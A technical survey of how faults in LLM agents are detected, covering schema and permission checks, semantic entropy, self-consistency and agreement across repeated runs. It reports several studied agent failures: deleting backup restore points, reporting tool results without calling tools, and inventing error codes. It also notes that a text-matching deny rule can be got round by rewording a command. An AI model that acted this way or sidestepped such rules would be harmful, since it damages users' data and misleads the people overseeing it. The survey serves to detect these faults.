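# Detecting hallucination, instruction conflict and ambiguity in LLM agents

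## Errors that pass format and rule checks

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and run cloud servers. Because an agent acts through its tools, a mistake may delete a file, charge a card or open a firewall, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong sentence.

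Engineers use fixed tests of each step's format and permissions to catch some agent errors. These tests miss semantic faults, which are outputs or actions that are valid in form but wrong in meaning. A well-formed, permitted step can still rely on an invented fact, drop one of two contradictory instructions, or answer a request the user did not mean.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message,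 which may take hundreds of rounds.

Researchers usually write one round as a triple. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 693 agent runs, uses u_t = (c_t, a_t, o_t), where c_t is the model's reasoning at step t, a_t is the action and o_t is the resulting observation. The sequence of triples is the trajectory. Each observation goes into the prompt for the next step, so a wrong value at step 2 becomes part of the input to step 3.

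*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of these errors by replacing one argument in a run's first tool call with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester for London, and comparing the result with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 such pairs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered run made no call that failed validation, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. The models were old and weak, which explains the high baseline error rate, and the tools were simulated, but the pairing isolates the effect of a single bad argument that no format check would stop.

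### What structural checks test

A structural check is a fixed test of form or permission. The most common kind compares a tool call with a schema, a machine-readable description of what the call must look like. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) divides this comparison into three parts: the function exists, the argument names match the definition and include all required ones, and each value has the declared type. Codex's shell tool, for example, requires a field named "command" that holds a list. Some model providers also constrain the model during generation, so that it can almost never produce an object that violates the schema.

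Pattern checks examine the text of a value, such as its length or the symbols it contains, while allow-lists and deny-lists govern whole actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user writes rules such as `Bash(git log *)`, which permits every command that starts with those two words. The harness checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The harness enforces these rules, not the model, so no wording in a prompt can loosen them. However, the rules match text, so one that refuses commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which performs the same operation. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule is not a security boundary. At a lower level, the access rules of the operating system or cloud platform determine what the agent's account may read, change or delete.

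### A merchant ID and a backup folder

MARCO is an Amazon system that carries out tasks for restaurant and retail businesses through chat. *MARCO* (Shrimal, Kanagaraj and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the system's static rules: a merchant ID must be an alphanumeric string of 6 to 8 characters. Suppose a restaurant owner asks why a dish is selling badly but supplies no ID, and the model fills in "QX7304". The call passes every format check because the function exists, the field holds a string, and the string has six characters, all letters or digits. The lookup fails and exposes the error if nobody owns that ID, but if another restaurant owns it, the agent receives a well-formed sales report for the wrong business.

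Shrimal and colleagues anticipated this. Their harness also requires that a value appear somewhere in the user's earlier messages, and "QX7304" would fail that test. This goes beyond checking form, since it compares the value with the context. But if an owner mentions two restaurants by ID, both IDs pass, even though one is wrong for the question at hand. And a correct ID that the agent looked up with a tool would fail, because the user never typed it.

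*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the other example to motivate a system in which several models vote on risky changes. An agent must keep a database's disks below 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95%, decides that old backups can be deleted, and sees a folder named `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups still being made, but the folder holds the active restore points, the only copies from which the company could rebuild its database. The agent runs `rm -rf /backups/active/*`. The command passes the checks because its syntax is correct, it matches the permitted patterns, and the agent's role allows it to delete files. The error lies in how the agent interpreted "active", and nothing in the command shows what that word means in the company's naming scheme.

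Someone could write a rule that protects the folder, but they would have to think of it beforehand. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incident reports from an agent system in production, where thousands of tests and hundreds of declarative checks prevented none of the novel incidents but blocked 87% from recurring. The first result may understate how much the checks prevented, because an incident that a check prevents leaves no report. The 87% is more informative, as it shows that rules work well on faults people have already met.

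Ordinary error handling also misses semantic faults. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that an edit aimed at the wrong place in a file may fail to apply, which is visible and recoverable, or it may apply in the wrong place and corrupt the file without any error. In the second case, code that retries after an error never runs. Tool responses can also be wrong without raising an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies responses that are well formed and carry the status code for success but contain a wrong number. In its tests, an agent with no further protection gave a wrong answer 74.0% of the time.

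A model's output can follow the required format and still be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models convert 300 restaurant orders into structured objects. With schema enforcement on, all four produced valid objects every time, but the strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, got only 81.3% of the orders right. Qwen3-30B got 30.7% right and Gemma-2-2B got 2.0%. Gemma-2-2B also accepted 41.7% of all orders despite a conflict with an allergy, a diet or the menu. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy was not significantly different, at 83.0%, when the prompt only described the format. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, found the same gap between validity and accuracy among 21 models that extracted data from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4 returned valid objects 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the individual values were correct.

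Both benchmarks use strict marking. Li counts an order as wrong if it omits a default size, and Singh and colleagues count "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The failure rates therefore overstate the harm, and stronger models have appeared since. But some failures are clear errors. In Li's test, a customer asks for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3 orders both with avocado.

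### What rules do well

Rules are still useful. Gurram's rule-based monitor takes about 7 millionths of a second per run, while asking a second model takes seconds and costs money. Rules always give the same verdict on the same input, and a person can read the rule to see why. They also catch many faults. With format, function and parameter checks, and up to two retries after a failure, MARCO's accuracy with Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 66.3% to 94.5% on restaurant conversations and from 60.9% to 92.7% on retail ones. This added 1.5 and 1.2 seconds, respectively. Most of the gain came from the simplest check, which tests the output format. Without it, accuracy on the restaurant set fell to 73.4%, while removing either of the two parameter checks lowered accuracy by about three points.

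In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) credit AgentSpec, a small language for writing runtime rules, with preventing unsafe executions in over 90% of code-agent cases, though they think no single layer of protection can suffice. Rules can also catch some faults that sound semantic. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. A harness can catch the crudest of these cases by counting tool calls. Likewise, when Qwen3 accepts a burger with pineapple from a menu that offers no pineapple, a menu lookup can catch the error.

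A rule is the right tool when someone can state the fault in advance and a program can look up the facts that decide it, even if the fault is one of meaning. The example of the bowls with avocado fails the first condition, at least for any practical number of rules. The backup folder example fails both until somebody records what "active" means.

### Three faults and three comparisons

Semantic faults in agents fall into three broad kinds. A hallucination is content or an action that the facts, the context or the tool results do not support, such as the invented merchant ID. An instruction conflict exists when the agent cannot follow all the instructions in its context. In one of Li's examples, a customer says "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and Qwen3 accepts the fries with cheese sauce and ignores the dairy restriction without saying so. An underspecified request is ambiguous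 or omits something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants, for example when a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order".

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists hallucination, conflicting instructions and ambiguous prompts separately among fifteen failure modes. It classes hallucination as a failure of the model's reasoning, which can occur even when the prompt is correct. It classes the other two as failures of the input, which are present before the model generates any output.

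That difference matters for detection because each type of fault requires comparing the agent's step with something different. To detect a hallucination, a checker compares the step with evidence such as documents, tool results or facts about the world. It can do this only after the model has asserted or done something, and the comparison is only as good as the evidence, which may be incomplete or, as with the silent API failures, itself wrong.

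Detecting an instruction conflict requires comparing the instructions with each other. Everything needed is already in the context, so a check can run before the agent acts. Checking the output against the facts may miss the conflict, since an agent that follows one instruction perfectly and ignores the other can produce a true and well-formed result. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly. A context with 40 instructions contains 780 pairs, and some instructions conflict only in particular circumstances or only when three of them apply together.

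When a request is underspecified, checking the agent's action requires knowing what the user intended, and the trajectory may not contain enough evidence to determine that. Suppose a customer with two orders asks an agent to "cancel my order", meaning Tuesday's, and the agent cancels Thursday's. The agent has said nothing false and disobeyed no instruction. At best, a detector can flag that the request could mean several things, and someone must then infer the right meaning or ask the customer.

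Bensalem and colleagues make a related argument about safety in general. They argue that no single layer can certify that a plan matches the user's intent, that the environment permits it and that a machine can physically execute it safely, because these checks depend on information available at different stages. This is partly true by definition, since they count a component that receives all the information in turn as three layers rather than one. This section relies only on the weaker claim that a detector cannot find a fault if it lacks the information that makes the step a fault.

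These kinds of error can overlap. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, reports that agents invent things, including error codes, when no honest answer could satisfy their rules. The conflict then appears as a hallucination. An engineer who checks the error code against the logs will find that it was invented, but may spend a week working on the model's truthfulness while the contradictory rules stay in place. Vinay also notes that teams blame an unreliable model for contradictions in their own instructions.

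### Taxonomies of agent hallucination

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent hallucinations by what the action is unfaithful to: the task instructions, the history of the run, or the current observations of the environment. It also separates hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones. For example, clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, but opening the wrong page because the agent does not know the website is only an error, since the agent has not made anything up.

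*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by the stage of the agent's work. It lists five types (reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication between agents) and 18 causes, including vague goals. Liu and colleagues labelled 140 trajectories and grouped what they found into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use), with 14 subtypes such as a missing tool call or an incorrect argument.

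The schemes classify the deleted backups differently. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the deletion is unfaithful to an observation, the folder name. It fits best under reasoning in Lin and colleagues' survey, as a plan built on a misread object, and under planning in *AgentHallu*, as a misleading fact. The schemes also differ on what counts as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues include actions that follow an intention the user never stated, which amounts to underspecification. Liu and colleagues count any run that ends in a plausible but incorrect answer. Hallucination rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable unless the definitions are checked first.

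### How to read a detector's scores

The measures of a detector's quality all start from counts. Take an invented detector that examines 200 trajectories, 40 of them faulty.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound runs | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In an example with 200 runs, 40 are faulty, and a detector flags 50 runs, 30 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of faulty runs that the detector flags, 30 of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags, 20 of 160, or 12.5%. If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, precision falls as faults become rarer. Accuracy is the share of all runs that the detector classifies correctly, 170 of 200, or 85%. It is misleading when most runs are sound, because a detector that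 never flagged anything would still score 80% in this example.

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.67 here. It is high only if both precision and recall are high. For comparison, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to decide which of their trajectories contained a hallucination, it scored an F1 of 70.2 out of 100, while random guessing scored 48.5.

Most detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, so the number of runs they flag depends on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random faulty run as more suspect than a random sound one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports values from 0.62 to 0.78 for a method that runs an agent repeatedly and compares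 the answers. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), scores computed from one model's internal probabilities reach at most 0.62 on a set of customer-service tasks.

An AUROC of 0.62 means that, given one failed run and one successful run picked at random, the detector ranks the failed one as more suspect 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It does not mean that the detector catches 62% of faults. If the scores of faulty and sound runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches about 24% of the faults, or nine or ten of the 40, at the table's false alarm rate of 12.5%. Under the same assumption, matching the table's detection rate would take an AUROC of about 0.90. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds a mean AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that agents state at the final step, but by then the actions have already happened.

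Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If a model states 90% confidence on 100 runs and 70 succeed, it is overconfident by 20 points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual summary measure, expected calibration error. Runs are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. If a second bin has 100 runs with 60% confidence and 55 successes, the error across both bins is (20 + 5)/2, or 12.5 points. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects both calibration and ranking. A model that states 80% confidence on every run and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated,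 but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

In selective prediction, the agent answers only when a reliability score passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. If the harness in the example holds back the 50 runs that raised an alarm, coverage is 75% and the error rate among the remaining 150 falls from 20% to 6.7%. Holding back 50 runs at random is the fair comparison. It would also reduce the number of wrong answers, from 40 to about 30, because there are fewer answers, but the error rate would stay at 20%. Gurram applied this test to the rule-based monitor that runs in 7 millionths of a second and found that it lowered the share of wrong answers no better than abstaining at random.

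## Comparing repeated answers to one question

One way to score an answer's reliability is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Researchers call this agreement self-consistency. The method needs no reference documents, and some versions work without access to the model's internals. An agent can apply it to any step that answers a question, such as which database a support ticket refers to. Comparing whole runs is harder because two runs can reach the same result through different steps.

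### Why invented details vary

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If someone repeatedly asks when a famous bridge opened, almost every answer gives the same year, because that year appeared many times in the training data and the model puts nearly all its probability on it. For an obscure footbridge, the model may have learned only what a plausible opening year looks like, so it spreads its probability over many years and the answers differ.

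Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove two theorems about questions with exactly one right answer. If a model's probability is spread widely across answers, no answer can have a high probability, including the right one. If the probability is concentrated, most of it is on a single answer, but that answer may be right or badly wrong. Agreement among repeated answers therefore supports an answer only to the extent that the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

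### Semantic entropy

Counting identical strings would not measure agreement well, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure in three steps:

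1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A second, smaller model often makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

In the original version, p(c) comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. Commercial providers do not always reveal these probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version, in which p(c) is the share of samples in the group.

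Suppose a model is asked ten times who designed a town library, and it gives one name six times, a second name three times and a third name once. The entropy of the answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and would reach the maximum for ten samples, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, if all ten differed.

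The grouping step can separate answers that don't conflict. "In 1932" entails "in the early 1930s", but the reverse does not hold, so a strict test that requires entailment in both directions puts the two answers in different groups, which inflates the entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues found that both versions tracked the rate of hallucination in question answering. In more recent comparisons, several other methods perform about as well as semantic entropy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming tasks, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two other agreement scores, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both use the similarity between every pair of answers instead of sorting the answers into strict groups. Deg averages these similarities, and EigV uses them to estimate how many distinct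 meanings the answers contain.

However, Ou and colleagues also found that performance depended on the task and generation settings, and the advantage does not always appear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 scores on five models. On its 539 questions with one right answer, semantic entropy and EigV both had a mean AUROC of 0.79, and Deg had 0.78.

### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

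Semantic entropy gives one number for a whole answer, which suits short answers. Two generated biographies almost never entail each other, because each contains some detail the other lacks. Ten biographies could therefore form ten groups even if every statement in them were true.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, handles longer text by checking each sentence of one answer against other samples. They presented it as needing neither outside documents nor access to the model's internals. Suppose a biography says that a chemist worked in Leeds and won a certain prize. If the other samples all mention Leeds but name different prizes, only the sentence about the prize looks suspect. This shows an engineer which claim to check, but it takes more comparisons. Checking 12 sentences against ten other samples takes 120, whereas grouping ten short answers takes at most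 45.

### The number of samples and other settings

Each sample takes money and time, so most users draw about ten, which is often too few to see every answer the LLM might give. Under a simple statistical model in which some answers are much more common than others, McCabe and colleagues expect ten samples to miss at least one answer when more than four answers are possible. The discrete version of semantic entropy assigns zero probability to answers missing from the sample, so it is too low on average.

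Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. They can use the Good–Turing estimator, which relies on the number of species caught exactly once, because many such singletons suggest that more species remain unseen. For n sampled answers that fall into k groups, f₁ of them singletons, the estimated total number of groups is kn/(n − f₁). For the library architect this is 3 × 10/(10 − 1), or 3.3 groups instead of the three observed. The Chao–Shen estimator applies a related correction to the entropy. It shrinks the observed shares, here by a tenth, and gives extra weight to groups that ten draws could easily have missed. This raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

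The Good–Turing formula divides by zero when all the samples differ, so McCabe and colleagues use EigV in that case and otherwise take the larger of the two estimates. They tested the resulting entropy on five small models and four sets of questions, with 100 samples per question as the reference. With ten samples, their correction reduced the mean squared error by 31% to 64%.

A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect errors better, though. When McCabe and colleagues ranked methods by how well they flagged wrong answers, the estimated number of groups did better than the corrected entropy. The number of groups also outranked all but one of the other methods that need only the model's answers.

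*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates m, the total probability of the unseen answers. It starts with a trial value of m, scales down the observed shares so that the total stays at 1, and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen answers. It then calculates how much probability ten draws from that distribution would be expected to miss, and adjusts m until the two values match. In simulations with 72 distributions and ten draws each, SENECA had the lowest average error of the methods tested whenever there were more possible answers than draws. A variant of SENECA came third at flagging wrong answers from language models.

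These corrections help when the samples already disagree. If all ten agree, there are no singletons, and both the Chao–Shen estimate and SENECA stay at 0.

A threshold tuned for one score and one temperature may not carry over to another. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) points out that as the temperature approaches zero, every sample comes out the same and the AUROC often falls to 0.5. For one model and one dataset, it also compares the tenth of questions that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the tenth that EigV rated most uncertain. The two lists shared about 24% of their questions, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

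### Questions with several right answers

Samples can also vary because a question has more than one right answer. Tomov and colleagues give the example of naming one essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. If ten samples split 6/3/1 among these, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the same as for a 6/3/1 split among three guesses at the library's architect.

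Tomov and colleagues express the difference with a formula. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's distribution. The total uncertainty is their cross-entropy, which equals H(p*) + KL(p*‖p). The first term measures how varied the right answers are. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, which reflects a lack of knowledge. Sampling the model gives information only about p. The same p could match p* exactly, making the second term zero, or be far from it, making that term large, so no calculation on the samples alone can separate the two terms.

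Tomov and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy ranks questions by a model's lack of knowledge. Across six models, it scored 0.73 to 0.91 (apparently AUROC) when questions had one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on a set of questions with several. But they estimated p*, the reference distribution over right answers, by counting how often facts appear in Wikipedia. A model that always names Elsa when asked for a princess in *Frozen* therefore counts as partly ignorant because Anna is also in the counts, even though Elsa would satisfy anyone who asked for one princess.

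*Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer. It uses three versions of each question: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that is ambiguous because it lacks a detail needed to answer it. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy. The last column combines the single-answer and ambiguous questions.

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
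|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

Questions with several right answers reduce the score's reliability most on the two strongest models. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger model has learned several and alternates between them. If so, the false alarms get worse as models learn more. But the figures for GPT-4.1 are imprecise because it got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong.

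Newer models show a similar pattern. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, *Why Don't You Know?* uses the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 if it works perfectly. EigV's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.41 on GPT-5.4 and from 0.51 to 0.31 on GPT-5.6 when questions had several right answers.

### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can instead make a model's answers more consistent. One question in *Why Don't You Know?* asks which Indo-Aryan language, "mainly spoken in that region", India officially recognises, without saying which region. The model should ask which region is meant, but models tended to choose one interpretation and repeat it. Their sampled answers therefore agreed, and the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. As the table shows, adding such questions lowered the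 AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.02 to 0.10.

The five models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three never did. The prompt probably contributed, since it told them to "provide only the answer". A model with freer instructions might ask more often. But agent harnesses often require only a value in a fixed format, which makes it just as hard for an agent to ask for clarification or point out a problem.

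An ambiguous question can also make a model's answers disagree. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which can reasonably be answered with "anagram" or "dyslexia". A model that gives weight to both readings will alternate between them and appear not to know the answer. Agreement among the samples therefore depends on how strongly the model favours one reading, which is weak evidence of whether the user meant that reading.

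Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores predict errors well on clear questions but poorly on ambiguous ones. They therefore trained a separate error predictor for each kind and weighted the two by an estimate of the question's ambiguity. This and a related method raised the prediction rejection ratio of some scores by more than ten points out of 100. However, ambiguity is hard to estimate. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 on one dataset, compared with 0.73 for the model's internal activity. A harness with access only to the samples can detect that they differ, but it has little basis for choosing between looking up a fact and asking the user.

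### Errors that the model repeats

A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples. Drawing more samples does little to expose the error, because they all come from the same probability distribution. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 98% of the time, ten samples will all repeat it about 82% of the time. The entropy is then 0, the same as when the model correctly repeats a well-known fact.

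In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They took each model's most likely answer, drew 15 more samples, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were consistent. The lower scores follow largely from the definition, because errors selected for agreement between samples have entropy near 0, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and so have higher entropy.

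They compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models improved, agreement checks could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for current ones. Different models often make different consistent errors. For example, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those that Qwen2.5-14B made. This is one reason to compare answers across models.

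A strong habit from training is one plausible source of consistent errors. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short digital logic problems, some of which redefined a familiar symbol. One prompt defined AB as A + B, where + means "or", and asked the model to simplify AB + A'B, where A' means "not A". Under this definition, the expression becomes A + B + A' + B, which is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini instead used the textbook meaning of AB, "A and B", and answered B. Another prompt defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but Claude kept to the standard meaning.

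Thota and colleagues argue that checks based on variation between answers, such as SelfCheckGPT, are poor at catching these errors because the models answer consistently. That is plausible, since the textbook meaning is so common in the training data that it would dominate every sample. But they took only one response per prompt, so they did not measure consistency. Their counts also conflict. One table marks all three models wrong for assuming an unstated convention, while another attributes no such errors to two of them. The study gives clear examples of these errors but no reliable estimate of how common they are.

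An agent faces the same risk whenever a company uses an ordinary word in a special sense. If the model in He and Yu's backup example strongly favours the wrong meaning of "active", asking it ten times what the folder contains will produce the same wrong answer each time.

Despite such cases, agreement scores carry information about truth, because many errors vary from one answer to the next. The scores reach an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85 on questions with one right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude from the cases above that the scores measure stability rather than truth and are "fundamentally blind to factual reality", which goes too far as a description of their performance. They reply to this objection that easy cases dominate the average, and that users act on individual answers. They would fix the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and report the share of errors caught.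 On this much harder test, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 5% of errors at a 0.1% false alarm rate, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

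## Comparing repeated runs of an agent

Each run of an agent produces a trajectory as well as an answer. To use disagreement between runs as a warning, an engineer must first decide what to compare, because two trajectories can match in one respect and differ in another.

### Five ways to compare three runs

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop to exchange a blue kettle for a red one of the same size and say what it will cost. An agent handles the request three times, each time from the same starting point.

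| Run | Actions in order | Cost given to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find order, check stock, exchange item, send message | $5 |
| 2 | check stock, find order, read customer profile, exchange item, send message | $5 |
| 3 | find order, check stock, exchange item, send message | $8 |

Runs 1 and 2 exchange the kettle correctly. Run 3 picks a larger red kettle, which is wrong.

The simplest measure is the agreement score, the share of runs that give the most common answer. Here the score is 2/3, or 0.67. It suits tasks that end in a short answer, but many agents end with a paragraph. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks with simulated tools, and fewer than 5% of the final texts matched word for word. A language model can check whether two closing messages contradict each other, but these are only the agent's own account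 of what it did.

Other measures compare the actions. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* takes one run as the reference, here run 1, and averages how well the others match it. First-action consistency is the share of other runs that start with the same action as the reference. Of the two other runs, only run 3 does, so the consistency is 0.5.

Action-set consistency compares the kinds of action in two runs, ignoring order and repetition. It uses Jaccard overlap, which is the number of kinds that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in at least one. Runs 1 and 2 share four of five kinds, which gives 0.8, and runs 1 and 3 share all four, which gives 1. The average of these two values is 0.9.

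A related measure accounts for order by counting the edits that turn one sequence into the other. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two edits, adding a stock check at the start and replacing the later stock check with the profile lookup. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer run and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.6, and the average with run 3 is 0.8.

The trajectory equivalence rate is the share of other runs that reach the same outcome as the reference run. A judge (a model prompted to assess trajectories) compares each of these runs with the reference to determine whether the outcomes match. Of runs 2 and 3, only run 2 matches, so the rate is 0.5.

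The action measures rate run 3 as a perfect match and run 2 as the outlier, which is backwards. They record which tools the agent called but not the arguments, and the error is in an argument.

Yagubyan measured similarity across runs, which averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Models completed 90.2% of runs correctly when their tool sequences were highly similar, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Agreement on arguments had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That is reasonable for typical variation, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores case. But in Gurram's experiment, one wrong argument of the right type raised the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points. A check that ignores arguments will miss such errors, which have little effect on an average over many tasks because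 most differences in arguments are harmless.

### Agreement on 200 trivia questions

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested whether agreement between runs predicts correct answers. It used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant. The agent could search their titles, retrieve a paragraph and submit an answer. Four models each answered every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

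Models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs on the same question. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model took at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where it took four or more. Part of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions produce both varied runs and wrong answers. Controlling for difficulty weakened the association for three models and removed it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector can still use the association if it is deployed on a similar mix of easy and hard questions.

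The table shows two ways of using three runs. In a majority vote, the agent gives the most common answer. With a filter, a form of selective prediction, it answers only if all three runs agree. The AUROC column shows how well disagreement among all ten runs identified wrong majority answers.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage | AUROC |
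|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 0.78 |

The AUROC values are slightly flattering, because the study reports whichever measure of disagreement worked best for each model.

### Why filtering beats voting

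Voting added 0.1 to 2 points, while filtering added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. A simple probability model explains most of the difference. If each run answers a question correctly with probability q, and all wrong runs give the same wrong answer, the majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 0.6 to about 0.65 when q = 0.6, but lowers it from 0.4 to about 0.35 when q = 0.4. On a mix of such questions, the gains and losses cancel.

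A filter treats both questions the same way, because the probability that all three runs agree, q³ + (1 − q)³, is 28% for each. The harness therefore holds back most of these doubtful questions. Questions with q near 1 nearly always pass, but so do questions with q near 0, which the agent consistently gets wrong.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* adds that agents' mistakes tend to be systematic. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong person early on spends the rest of the run on that person. The study contrasts its small gains from voting with the gains of 5 to 17 points that earlier work found on reasoning problems without tools.

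However, filtering also withholds many right answers. In single runs, Claude gives 81.5 right and 18.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the filter, about 54 right and 7.5 wrong answers remain, so the harness withholds about 27 right answers to stop 11 wrong ones.

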